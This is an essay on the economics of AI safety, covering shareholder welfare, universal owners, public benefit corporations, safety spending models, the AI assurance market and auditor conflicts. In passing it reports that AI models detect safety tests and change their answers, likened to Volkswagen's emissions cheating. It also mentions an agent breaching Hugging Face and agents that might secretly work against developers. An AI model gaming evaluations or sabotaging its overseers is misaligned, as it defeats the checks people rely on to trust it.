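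Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that a company should serve its shareholders, but that shareholders care about more than money. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage should want their company to do the same. Friedman's answer is that the company should pay out the $100 and let shareholders spend it. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since shareholders can donate as easily as the company can, but not when the same decision produces both the profit and the harm. For example, if shareholders worry about mass shootings, it may be cheaper for Walmart to stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than for shareholders to spend the profits on gun control.

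In their model, a shareholder votes for the less harmful choice if

$$\lambda > \frac{\pi_{\text{dirty}} - \pi_{\text{clean}}}{d}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the shareholder gives to harm suffered by others, $d$ is the harm avoided, and the numerator is the profit given up. For the bank, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 3, or about 0.13. A shareholder who counts a dollar lost by a stranger as at least 13 cents would vote for the project. The shareholders couldn't carry out the project themselves, because only the bank has its fraud records.

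Managers could abuse this freedom by calling their own preferences ethical. Hart and Zingales consider that a legitimate worry and want shareholders to vote on such policies. Even without a vote, a board can ask its largest shareholders whether they would accept the $400,000 loss.

### The universal-owner argument

A universal owner is an investor, such as a large pension fund, that owns shares across nearly the whole market. It can't escape a threat to the whole economy by selling shares because, as the website Universal Owners points out, it would still be invested in that economy. Such investors matter because institutions held about 78% of the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, by 2017, according to a summary of *Externalities and the common owner*.

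Suppose a firm worth $100 billion can earn $50 million from an action that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the market. The firm's expected loss is $10 million, so it still expects to gain $40 million. But if the whole market is worth $100 trillion, its owners have an expected loss of $10 billion. The firm therefore has a financial incentive to go ahead, but the market's owners should want to stop it, even though many of them also own the firm.

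Meta shareholder James McRitchie tried to turn this reasoning into a legal duty. He claimed that Meta's directors had to consider the harm its social networks did to its shareholders' other investments. Laster (2024) dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* because directors of a Delaware corporation serve shareholders as investors in that corporation alone. Founders who want a broader duty can write it into the charter.

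Directors may still choose to reduce such harms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). It notes that boards already accommodate diversified owners, for example by not buying unrelated businesses that would make their own company safer.

**When the probabilities are disputed**

By this calculation, the firm should refuse the $50 million only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 2,000, but investors who own the whole market should object if it is above 1 in 2 million. Nobody can distinguish a risk that small from zero, so investors who took the calculation literally could oppose almost any AI release.

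Experts may also disagree about whether the action makes a catastrophe more or less likely. If half of them think it adds a 1 in 10,000 risk and half think it removes one, the simple average is zero and the decision depends only on the $50 million. The argument is more useful when experts disagree only about the size of the risk. If one says 1 in 10,000 and another says 1 in a million, the owners lose either $10 billion or $100 million on average, and both are more than $50 million. The argument is also easier to apply to measurable harms, such as the emissions from powering data centres, which Pension Policy International's *US. State And Local Pensions Must Confront AI's Systemic Risks* discusses.

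**When owners can't coordinate.** A fund that owns 1% of the market has $1 trillion invested, and the firm's action costs it about $100 million on average. If a campaign to stop the firm costs $5 million and has a 5% chance of success, even a fund this large would only recover its costs. Smaller funds would have to share the cost, and each would prefer that the others paid. The fund's manager has even less reason to act, because at a fee of 0.05% a year, protecting $100 million of clients' money is worth only $50,000 a year to the manager.

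Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, raises further problems in the case of climate change. Most companies are private or have a controlling shareholder, and a manager who runs dozens of index funds faces conflicts between the funds. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls Meta. He owned 13.6% of its shares at the time of McRitchie's suit but had a majority of the votes.

Some pension funds and endowments have started to work together, in a group coordinated by the University of Cambridge, on risks that are "challenging if not impossible" for one fund to address. But Hart and Zingales point out that companies can behave like a monopoly when managers run them for their combined value. Owners who persuade AI developers to slow down together might therefore also lead them to raise prices together.

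Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will do the same thing if the firm refrains. Refraining then saves the market's owners an average of $1 billion instead of $10 billion, but $1 billion is still far more than the profit at stake. Refraining becomes the worse choice only if the rival is likely to be more dangerous. If the rival's version would add a 2 in 10,000 risk, refraining raises the expected risk from 1 to 1.8 in 10,000 and costs the owners an average of $8 billion.

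Every AI developer has an incentive to believe that its rivals are less safe. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer reasons that slowing down would change nothing and that it may be safer than the others. They can't all be the safest, so a board that relies on this argument should be able to name the rival, say what the rival would do worse and give some evidence. A universal owner also owns part of the rival, so it can instead press both companies to stop.

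### Public benefit corporations

Founders who want directors to weigh the public interest can set up a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to people other than its shareholders. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a note by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen in Delaware that are publicly traded or plan to be.

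The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. This duty is hard to enforce. Directors have no legal duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a patient harmed by such a company's AI can't sue over how the directors balanced these interests. Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, the threshold is $2 million of shares if that is less than 2%. At a $100 billion company, $2 million is 0.002% of the shares, and many institutions own that much.

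Winning a suit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one, because a decision meets the duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must tell shareholders at least every two years how well it has promoted the benefit, but it needn't publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

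A public benefit corporation can therefore behave almost like any other company, but the form protects directors who want to give up some profit. The first ruling on these directors' duties, in July 2026, showed this. A company short of capital had agreed to a financing that could raise two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the directors who negotiated it. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must seek the best value for shareholders. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, explains that Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests instead, and dismissed the case.

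The ruling suggests that such a board could reject the highest bid because the buyer would disband its safety team. The bank doesn't need this protection for a $400,000 project, since the business judgment rule already gives its directors enough discretion.

### How much society should spend on AI's extinction risk

Governments can pay for safety work that no company would fund alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will continue and works out how much of its income a country should spend to make extinction less likely. In the model, spending $x$ per person reduces the risk to

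$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the share of it that spending can remove, $N$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Society should spend until another dollar would be worth more as consumption than as protection.

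The baseline inputs are:

- a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, which arises once, after ten years
- half of that risk is avoidable
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part
- a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that US agencies use when they set safety rules
- future generations count for nothing

With these inputs, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, and the optimal amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson that the US should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

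The larger figures fail a simple check. Using Jones's figure of $85,000 for GDP per person, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. Cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The recommended programme therefore costs about four times what it is worth. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year.

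Spending 1% of GDP is easier to defend. Over ten years it would cost $8,500 per person, so it would have to cut the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points to be worth the money. The baseline inputs imply a cut of only about 0.03 points. But Jones also cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the same spending would cut the risk by about 0.17 points, which would justify it. The result depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured.

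Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk completely, even if the risk is near the bottom of experts' estimates. No known programme can remove it completely.

These percentages don't determine how much a company should spend. The benefit in Jones's model goes to the whole population, and a company's shareholders receive only a tiny part of it. The effect of the money also depends on who spends it. The claims firm could set aside 1% of its $400 million revenue and find nothing useful to do with the $4 million, whereas an AI developer could use the same sum to test a model for longer before release. Each further dollar also achieves less as others spend more. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would at least make competitors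 contribute too.

### Assessing a proposal

A board can judge a proposal more easily if its sponsor has to state how it would help, what would happen without it, what the company and outsiders would each gain, how to measure the result, and when to stop.

Suppose the claims firm has built a test that detects when an AI system wrongly recommends that an insurer refuse a patient's claim, and someone now proposes publishing it. The cost of building the test doesn't count toward this decision, because the firm needed it for its own work. Removing patient data, writing instructions and helping other companies use the test would cost another $800,000 over two years.

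| What to state | The firm's answer |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Other processors run the test, fix their AI and wrongly refuse fewer patients |
| Alternative | A 50% chance that someone else publishes an equally good test now |
| Private return | $200,000, from faults that outside users find in the test |
| Public return | $1.6 million over two years |
| Measure | Wrongful refusals per 10,000 claims |
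| Stopping rule | End support after a year if fewer than three processors use it or refusals haven't fallen |

The estimate of the public return assumes that the processors using the test handle 20 million claims a year and that the test prevents one wrongful refusal per 10,000 claims, or 2,000 a year. If each refusal would have cost a patient $800 in unpaid bills and lost time, patients save $3.2 million over two years. Half of those savings might have happened without the test, which leaves $1.6 million.

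The firm would lose $600,000, and its board should see that figure before any vague allowance for goodwill is subtracted. The board should reject the project on Friedman's view, but approve it on Hart and Zingales's if the firm's shareholders give strangers' losses a weight of more than 0.375. If the chance that someone else would publish an equally good test is above about 81%, the project costs the firm more than outsiders gain from it. A few calls to universities and AI suppliers would be a cheap way to improve the estimate of that chance before the board votes.

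Counting downloads would not show whether patients benefit. If ten processors want the test, the firm could give it to five chosen by lot and to the other five six months later, and compare the two groups' refusals over those six months. The firm should also stop work on the test if somebody publishes a better one.

### What companies and foundations have funded

The amounts donors announce are much easier to find than the results of their funding. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), it will provide AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, first in the US and later elsewhere. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the money as subsidised access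 to OpenAI's own tools.

This subsidy can be both public benefit and marketing. If 40% of the $1 billion goes to operators who would have paid full price, that $400 million gives them a discount on tools they would have bought anyway, and only the other $600 million could provide extra protection. OpenAI may also win long-term customers, and it made the pledge less than two months after its own AI agent had breached Hugging Face. But a water company that couldn't otherwise afford the tools is safer whatever OpenAI's motives were. To show that the subsidy worked, OpenAI would have to report how many serious flaws the subsidised operators fixed, compared with similar operators outside the programme.

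The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in October, an average of about $307,000 each. The foundation's first such fund, in 2025, was the same size. Recipients may use any company's AI or none, so these grants look much less like sales promotion. That freedom also makes the benefit harder to trace, because one group may spend its grant exploring AI and another may spend it on work it would have done anyway.

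Spending figures alone do not show whether a company's users come to less harm. In 2022, for example, Meta's board cited $5 billion of safety spending when it opposed four shareholder proposals, according to Laster's opinion. McRitchie contrasted this with the $44 billion that Meta had spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has a stronger claim to additionality. Since 2022, its free public database has offered more than 200 million predicted structures. Working out one structure in a laboratory can take months or years, so researchers would not have had most of these predictions otherwise. The structures are still an output, and patients benefit only if the structures lead to treatments sooner.

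Acumen Fund put $1.5 million into Dial 1298, an Indian ambulance service for poor patients, and accepted more risk than the expected return justified. With this money and technical help, the service expanded to new communities and then attracted investors who wanted a market return, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. A company could finance an AI diagnostic tool for rural clinics in the same way, by taking the early losses that ordinary lenders won't accept and withdrawing once those lenders are willing to fund it.

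## Selling AI safety products and services

Some founders think work on AI safety can attract ordinary investors, as Acumen's ambulance service eventually did. Their firms sell tools that make AI harder to misuse. They also sell AI assurance, which means testing, auditing, certifying and monitoring AI systems to give others evidence of how they behave. If enough customers buy these products and services for their own reasons, safety work will depend less on donors and on boards willing to lose money to help others.

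### What the firms sell, and to whom

Testing firms attack AI systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attacks against models and agents, according to Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (2026). The attacks include jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model reads. AI developers and companies that build on their models buy these tests.

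Once the system is in use, Fiddler's software can monitor it by tracing how an agent reached a decision, flagging made-up answers and keeping records for auditors. The claims firm could use it to find out why an agent recommended refusing a claim. Ordinary security software is little help with this because an agent with a valid password and approved tools can still make a bad decision or report work it never did.

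Goodfire, one of the firms that Hobbhahn lists in *The case for AGI safety products*, makes tools for examining a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. These tools need access to those workings, so the most likely buyers are AI developers.

A certificate shows customers that somebody has checked a supplier's AI or procedures. The British Standards Institution, for example, examines algorithms and datasets to verify that a system performs as intended, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

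Other firms secure the computers that AI runs on. Opaque, which Anthropic bought in October 2026, lets AI work on sensitive data while the hardware protects that data (Kovacs, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, 2026). Lucid Computing proves where a model is running, which matters to a bank that has to keep its data in Europe. Geoff Ralston, whose fund has invested in Lucid, writes in *How profits can drive AI safety* that the fund also backs work on identity checks. Such checks could help a bank tell a customer's real voice from a cloned one.

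Most of these products could address an everyday problem and a much more severe one:

| Product | Usual buyer | Everyday problem | Severe risk it might reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers and deployers | A chatbot reveals customer data | A model helps someone make a biological weapon |
| Monitoring | Deployers | An agent pays a fake invoice | An agent secretly works against its developer |
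| Tools that inspect models | Developers | A model gives biased answers | A model hides its aims during tests |
| Certification | Suppliers seeking contracts | A customer's lawyers want proof | A developer ignores its own safety rules |
| Secure hardware | Banks, hospitals, developers | Patient records leak | Someone steals a powerful model |
| Identity checks | Banks, online platforms | A fraudster clones a voice | Thousands of AI agents pose as people |

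### The commercial case

The argument that selling these products can be profitable and also make AI much safer needs five premises:

1. Companies use AI widely.
2. They bear the cost when it fails.
3. They can tell good safety products from bad ones.
4. They will pay an outsider for them.
5. What they buy also reduces severe risks.

A start-up needs only the first four to make money. Without the fifth it is an ordinary software company.

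Companies use AI widely, but demand for auditing it is stronger where mistakes are expensive and companies are used to having their work checked. A retailer whose AI drafts product descriptions hardly needs an auditor. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the market by Britain's technology department, names finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as the main customers of specialised assurance firms. Demand should spread as more companies move from AI that drafts text to agents that pay bills and make decisions.

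The second premise is only partly true, because customers and the public bear much of the harm from a failure. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some suppliers have promised to cover their customers' losses without limit to keep sales up. A customer with that promise has less reason to buy protection, though its supplier then has more. Companies do suffer reputational damage from failures that make headlines, which gives them a motive to prevent those failures. DSIT found that most users of AI assurance want it mainly to protect their reputation.

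If buyers can't judge quality, cheap products drive out good ones. DSIT considered the quality of the tools on sale unclear, and cited a review in which 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures. Only 35% of the business leaders DSIT surveyed were familiar with red teaming, the kind of attack testing that Dreadnode sells. Even a good test can mislead. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety*, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

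A buyer can test how well a product catches everyday faults. The claims firm could hide 100 wrong refusals among 10,000 old decisions and run two monitoring products on them. Suppose product A finds 90 of them but also flags 500 correct decisions, while product B finds 70 and flags only 50 correct ones. If each missed refusal costs $500 to put right and each check of a flagged decision costs $10, the total is $10,900 for A and $16,200 for B. If each check costs $40, B is cheaper, at $19,800 against $28,600 for A.

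This method fails for rare disasters. If a product lowered the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, a researcher would have to follow about 4,700 companies with the product and as many without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No start-up has that many comparable customers, so buyers have to judge such a product by the reasoning behind it and by laboratory tests.

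Outside sellers also compete with AI developers. OpenAI (2026) bought Promptfoo, a testing firm, to build its technology into Frontier, the platform where OpenAI's customers run agents. In Britain, developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers. Outsiders still have some advantages. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* reports that defence organisations use outside suppliers because the organisations lack skilled staff, want independent tests and may get a better price. A company that uses agents from several developers may also prefer one monitoring system for all of them. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups did not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

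### Does ordinary demand reduce severe risks?

The fifth premise is the hardest to establish. Hobbhahn's essay defends it for some products, which must be profitable and improve the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, builds tools for monitoring AI agents that write code, so the essay also makes the case for Apollo's own products.

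Hobbhahn expects the AI that automates AI research to be a scaled-up version of today's systems. If so, a method for catching misbehaviour in current agents should still be useful later, or at least be easier to adapt than a new one would be to invent. Everyday and severe problems also overlap. For instance, access limits that guard against dishonest employees also restrict misaligned AI agents. Monitoring is Hobbhahn's best example, because many companies want it and a better method can be extended to new kinds of failure.

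The essay suggests that AI safety could become a huge market by analogy with IT security, which it says is about 5–10% of the size of the IT market (it gives no source). At that ratio, a company that spends $10 million a year on AI would spend $500,000 to $1 million on making it safe. But companies buy IT security largely because attackers keep stealing from them, so the comparison works better for leaks and fraud than for catastrophes that have never happened and would mostly hurt other people. It also doesn't indicate what share of the money would go to severe risks.

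Critics say safety firms drift towards whatever sells, through steps that can each look sensible. For example, an engineer could spend a month on detecting sabotage by a future model, which no customer has asked for, or on a dashboard that wins a $500,000 contract. A firm that chooses the dashboard every month for three years has changed its purpose without deciding to. Hobbhahn accepts that market pressure can leave a firm "pulled sideways" from the core problem.

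Haize Labs tested AI for leading developers and sold monitoring to large companies. In September 2026 it was bought by Beacon, a Toronto holding company whose 45 software firms serve customers "from campgrounds to construction companies", as Dina reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (2026). The Haize team became Beacon's AI research group, and Haize's chief executive now leads work on the AI system that Beacon installs across its firms. Reliable software for campgrounds is useful, but it probably does less to prevent a catastrophe than testing the most capable models.

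Defenders reply that drift can be a correction, because grant-funded researchers can spend years on something nobody needs, while a firm whose product doesn't work loses customers. That is true for everyday problems, but customers won't leave over a catastrophe that the product would have missed but that never happened. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to the last column of the table.

Founders can partly protect a firm's original purpose. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an essay from the research organisation Apart, advises them to take outside investment late and to write bylaws that keep them in control. An investor who cares about severe risks could ask for a yearly test in which researchers train a model to sabotage its work and measure how often the product catches it. If the detection rate stops improving while sales grow, the firm has probably drifted from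 its original purpose.

Safety products can also encourage riskier use of AI. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, promotes its new switch for stopping AI agents by arguing that companies can use more agents if they are sure they can stop them. If the switch halves the risk from each agent but a company then runs three times as many, its total risk rises by half. The company may still gain overall, even if the public does not.

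### What a product is worth to its buyer

Suppose a product halves a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion loss, of which the buyer would bear $200 million. It is worth $10 million a year to society and $1 million to the buyer:

$$0.5\% \times \$2\text{ billion} = \$10\text{ million} \qquad 0.5\% \times \$200\text{ million} = \$1\text{ million}$$

The product will sell without outside help if it costs $300,000 a year to supply, but if it costs $3 million, nobody will buy it, even though each sale would leave society $7 million better off. The market therefore supplies too little of any protection that costs between $1 million and $10 million.

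Caution on the buyer's part closes only a little of this gap. Tomei and colleagues value a risky investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\text{RAV} = E(X) - \lambda\,\sigma(X)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return and $\lambda$ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty. The product reduces the standard deviation of the buyer's yearly loss from $19.9 million to $14.1 million. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the product is worth about $1.6 million to the buyer instead of $1 million. For it to be worth $10 million, $\lambda$ would have to be about 1.55. A company that cautious would pay $33 million a year to get rid of a risk that costs it $2 million a year on average.

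**Liability.** If courts made the buyer pay $600 million of the loss instead of $200 million, the product would be worth $3 million to the buyer and would just about sell. But if the buyer's whole business is worth $200 million, a legal duty to pay $2 billion gives it no more reason to buy, because it would go bankrupt either way. Liability therefore gives companies the weakest incentive to prevent the largest losses, unless the law also requires them to show in advance that they could pay.

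**Insurance.** If a buyer voluntarily insures its own potential loss of $200 million, installing the product can reduce the premium by only about $1 million a year, which is too little to justify buying a $3 million product. If the law required the buyer to carry $1 billion of cover for harm to others, the premium could fall by $5 million, and the product would sell. But insurers' willingness to offer that much cover is doubtful, because one fault could hit all their customers at once.

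**Procurement.** Suppose a hospital group buys AI only from suppliers that use the product, and a contract with the group is worth $4 million a year in profit. A supplier would pay up to $5 million for the product. But a competitor might sell a $200,000 certificate that satisfies the wording of the group's rule and prevents nothing. The group would do better to specify a result, such as the share of planted faults the product must catch, and run the test itself.

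### What the market has bought so far

Private start-ups rarely publish their revenue, so acquisition prices are some of the best public evidence of demand. CrowdStrike announced in November 2026 that it would buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, reportedly for $400 million and $95 million. To earn 10% a year on that money, it needs about $50 million of extra annual profit. The prices therefore show that CrowdStrike expects many customers, though the two firms may not have had many at the time of the deal.

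Other software companies are doing the same. SecurityWeek counted 13 deals involving AI companies among 426 security acquisitions in 2025, up from eight in 2024. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Palmer, 2026) describes security vendors' purchases of AI specialists as a theme of 2026. In August, Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security and compliance tools (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

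AI developers have been buyers too. OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Its leaders talked to the firm several times while staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. This is the best evidence that a tool with a bearing on severe risks can be worth a lot of money. But a developer that wants the tool for its own models may pay far more than the firm could earn from customers. If it succeeds, its competitors, which may need the tool just as much, could lose access to it. (Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers.)

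Failures are harder to count, because a start-up that is running out of money may also be sold. The sale prices of Haize Labs and Promptfoo are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether those sales were successful exits or rescues.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the country. These were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists and 33 companies that had built assurance for their own AI. Together they added about £1.01 billion to the economy, including £360 million from the specialists. British cybersecurity firms added £9.1 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity sector revenue reaches £14.7 billion in UK*. The figures come from different years, but they suggest that specialist AI assurance firms added about 4% as much to the economy as cybersecurity firms.

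Forecasts of the market vary widely. DSIT expected £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued, or growth of about 18% a year. Ten months later, the government's roadmap gave £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption fell, or about 30% a year. Tomei and colleagues cite a forecast that reducing AI risk will be worth $276 billion worldwide by 2030, more than the $184 billion that some studies expected the entire AI industry to reach in 2024. A founder can find a forecast to support almost any plan, so a start-up's business plan should rest on what named customers have agreed to pay.

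None of these totals separates ordinary security from work on severe risks. Apart's essay compares $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety, though both figures are several years old. A reader objected that the $67 billion included a lot of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and the reply conceded the point. The British figures are instead too broad, because they include general consulting and training. The evidence so far supports the first four premises for everyday problems, but for severe risks it is mostly developers' interest in a few firms.

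Investors who write about this market often have a financial stake in it. Ralston founded the Safe AI Fund, which has invested in the insurance start-up AIUC, the security firm Chimera and Lucid. Ralston argues in the essay that safety companies must become profitable because philanthropy and regulation alone won't be enough, and the fund makes money only if they do. Ralston is more persuasive when admitting, against that interest, that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned AI.

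### When the audited company pays the auditor

A company that hires a tester to find faults in its own AI wants accurate findings, but a conflict of interest arises when it hires an auditor to reassure someone else. For example, an AI supplier that wants to sell to the claims firm would like a clean report, and it also decides whether to hire the same auditor next year.

Credit ratings show what can happen when the company being assessed pays for the assessment. Until about 1970, investors paid rating agencies to judge how likely a borrower was to repay its bonds. The agencies then began charging the borrowers instead, perhaps because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's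 ratings were higher on average while it was the only one of the two charging borrowers. Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match once it charged them too.

The harm became clear in the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. AI auditors could face even more pressure to please their clients, since there are only a few leading developers and losing one could cost an auditor much of its income.

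Auditors' reputations also give them a reason to report faults, but only if someone would find out that they hadn't. Suppose an auditor expects $3 million of future profit from a client and will lose it by reporting a serious fault. If it stays quiet and the fault comes to light, other clients leave and it loses $30 million. Staying quiet is more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. A fault that wrongly refuses claims every day will come to light quickly, but one that causes a disaster in 1% of years has only about a 5% chance of being exposed within five years.

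Changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

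Someone would need the authority to do this for AI. A regulator could assign auditors and charge developers a fee to fund them. Customers could also organise the testing themselves. Ten claims processors that rent the same model could each pay $100,000 towards a $1 million test and choose the tester together. An eleventh could wait for the results and pay nothing, just as photocopiers let investors share agencies' credit ratings without paying for them. The developer would also have to give the tester access on terms at least as good as those METR has at Anthropic.

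### Making assurance a profession

Accountants and doctors also have conflicts of interest, but they must pass exams, follow codes of conduct and answer to professional bodies that can bar them from practising. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) examines whether AI assurance could become a profession of this kind. The study, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who work in the field or know it well.

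Groves and colleagues call an auditor a second party if it has a contract with the company it audits, and a third party if it doesn't. People sometimes describe both as independent, so a board that reads "independently audited" in a supplier's brochure should ask whether the auditor has a contract with the supplier.

The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical, legal and risk management expertise. They disagreed on who should set the standards or certify the professionals, and many suggested their own organisations. Several worried about standards that require only that a procedure exists. One auditor said that a company could meet some requirements of ISO 42001, the AI management standard, with almost no effort or an enormous amount, and that both would count equally.

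A New York City law shows how a precise standard can also go wrong. It requires independent audits of AI hiring tools that calculate the ratio between the rates at which a tool selects different groups. A tool that picks 10% of men and 10% of women at random gets a perfect ratio, though it is useless for finding good employees. Some interviewees thought the law was worthwhile anyway because it makes audits normal. Others feared that weak standards would turn assurance into a formality.

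Experienced auditors may not bother to get professional certificates, in which case holding one could become a sign of inexperience. The skills they certify also go out of date. One interviewee said that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

Interviewees said regulation and customer demand would make companies pay for better assurance, though few expected much regulation soon. One proposed making annual audits compulsory from 2027 so that companies would prepare for them in advance. Another warned that complicated rules could hand the market to the four largest accounting firms, which they thought had largely happened under EU rules for online platforms. Two doubted that companies had enough reason to buy assurance without regulation and liability, which is consistent with the gap between $1 million and $10 million in the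 price example.

Groves and colleagues find both an encouraging example and a warning in the car industry. Volvo developed the three-point seat belt in 1959, published the design for others to use and tested it thoroughly. Laws later made seat belts compulsory. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and made the engine look cleaner than it was. AI models that change their answers when they detect a safety test create a similar problem for auditors, even if nobody designed them to cheat.

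The British government is building the AI assurance profession gradually. According to its roadmap, none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. UKAS is now developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies under ISO 42001. The government plans a voluntary code of ethics and a list of required skills before any formal register of professionals. It decided that certifying auditors' methods would be premature, partly because a similar scheme for security products typically takes six months to a year, by which time a developer might have replaced its model. The government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, about 1% of what the assurance industry adds to the economy each year.

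techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* says that the trade association will bring both sellers and buyers of assurance into the work. That should keep the rules practical, but sellers have an interest in rules that their current products already satisfy. A later Ada Lovelace Institute report found limited evidence that current methods of AI assurance work, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). A profession could make auditors more honest and consistent before anyone knows whether their methods prevent harm. Until then, a company that buys assurance should keep some of the budget for planting its own faults and seeing whether the auditor finds them.

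## Whether AI developers profit from being safe

Auditors and safety start-ups would matter less if AI developers made more money by being careful. People who think safety is profitable may mean that safety work makes models more useful, that a reputation for safety wins customers, or that caution pays over the long run even if it costs money at first. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. For example, training a chatbot not to insult people improves the product even if no customer has heard of the developer's safety policy.

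### The alignment tax and its opposite

An alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of making an AI system safe. In image recognition, for example, an attacker can make a model misread a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a model to resist this. Its accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, so a customer who faced no attacks would be paying for a worse product.

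Other safety work improves the product, which some people call an alignment windfall. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. There was still some tax, because the training lowered scores on some reading and translation tests, but the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original training data.

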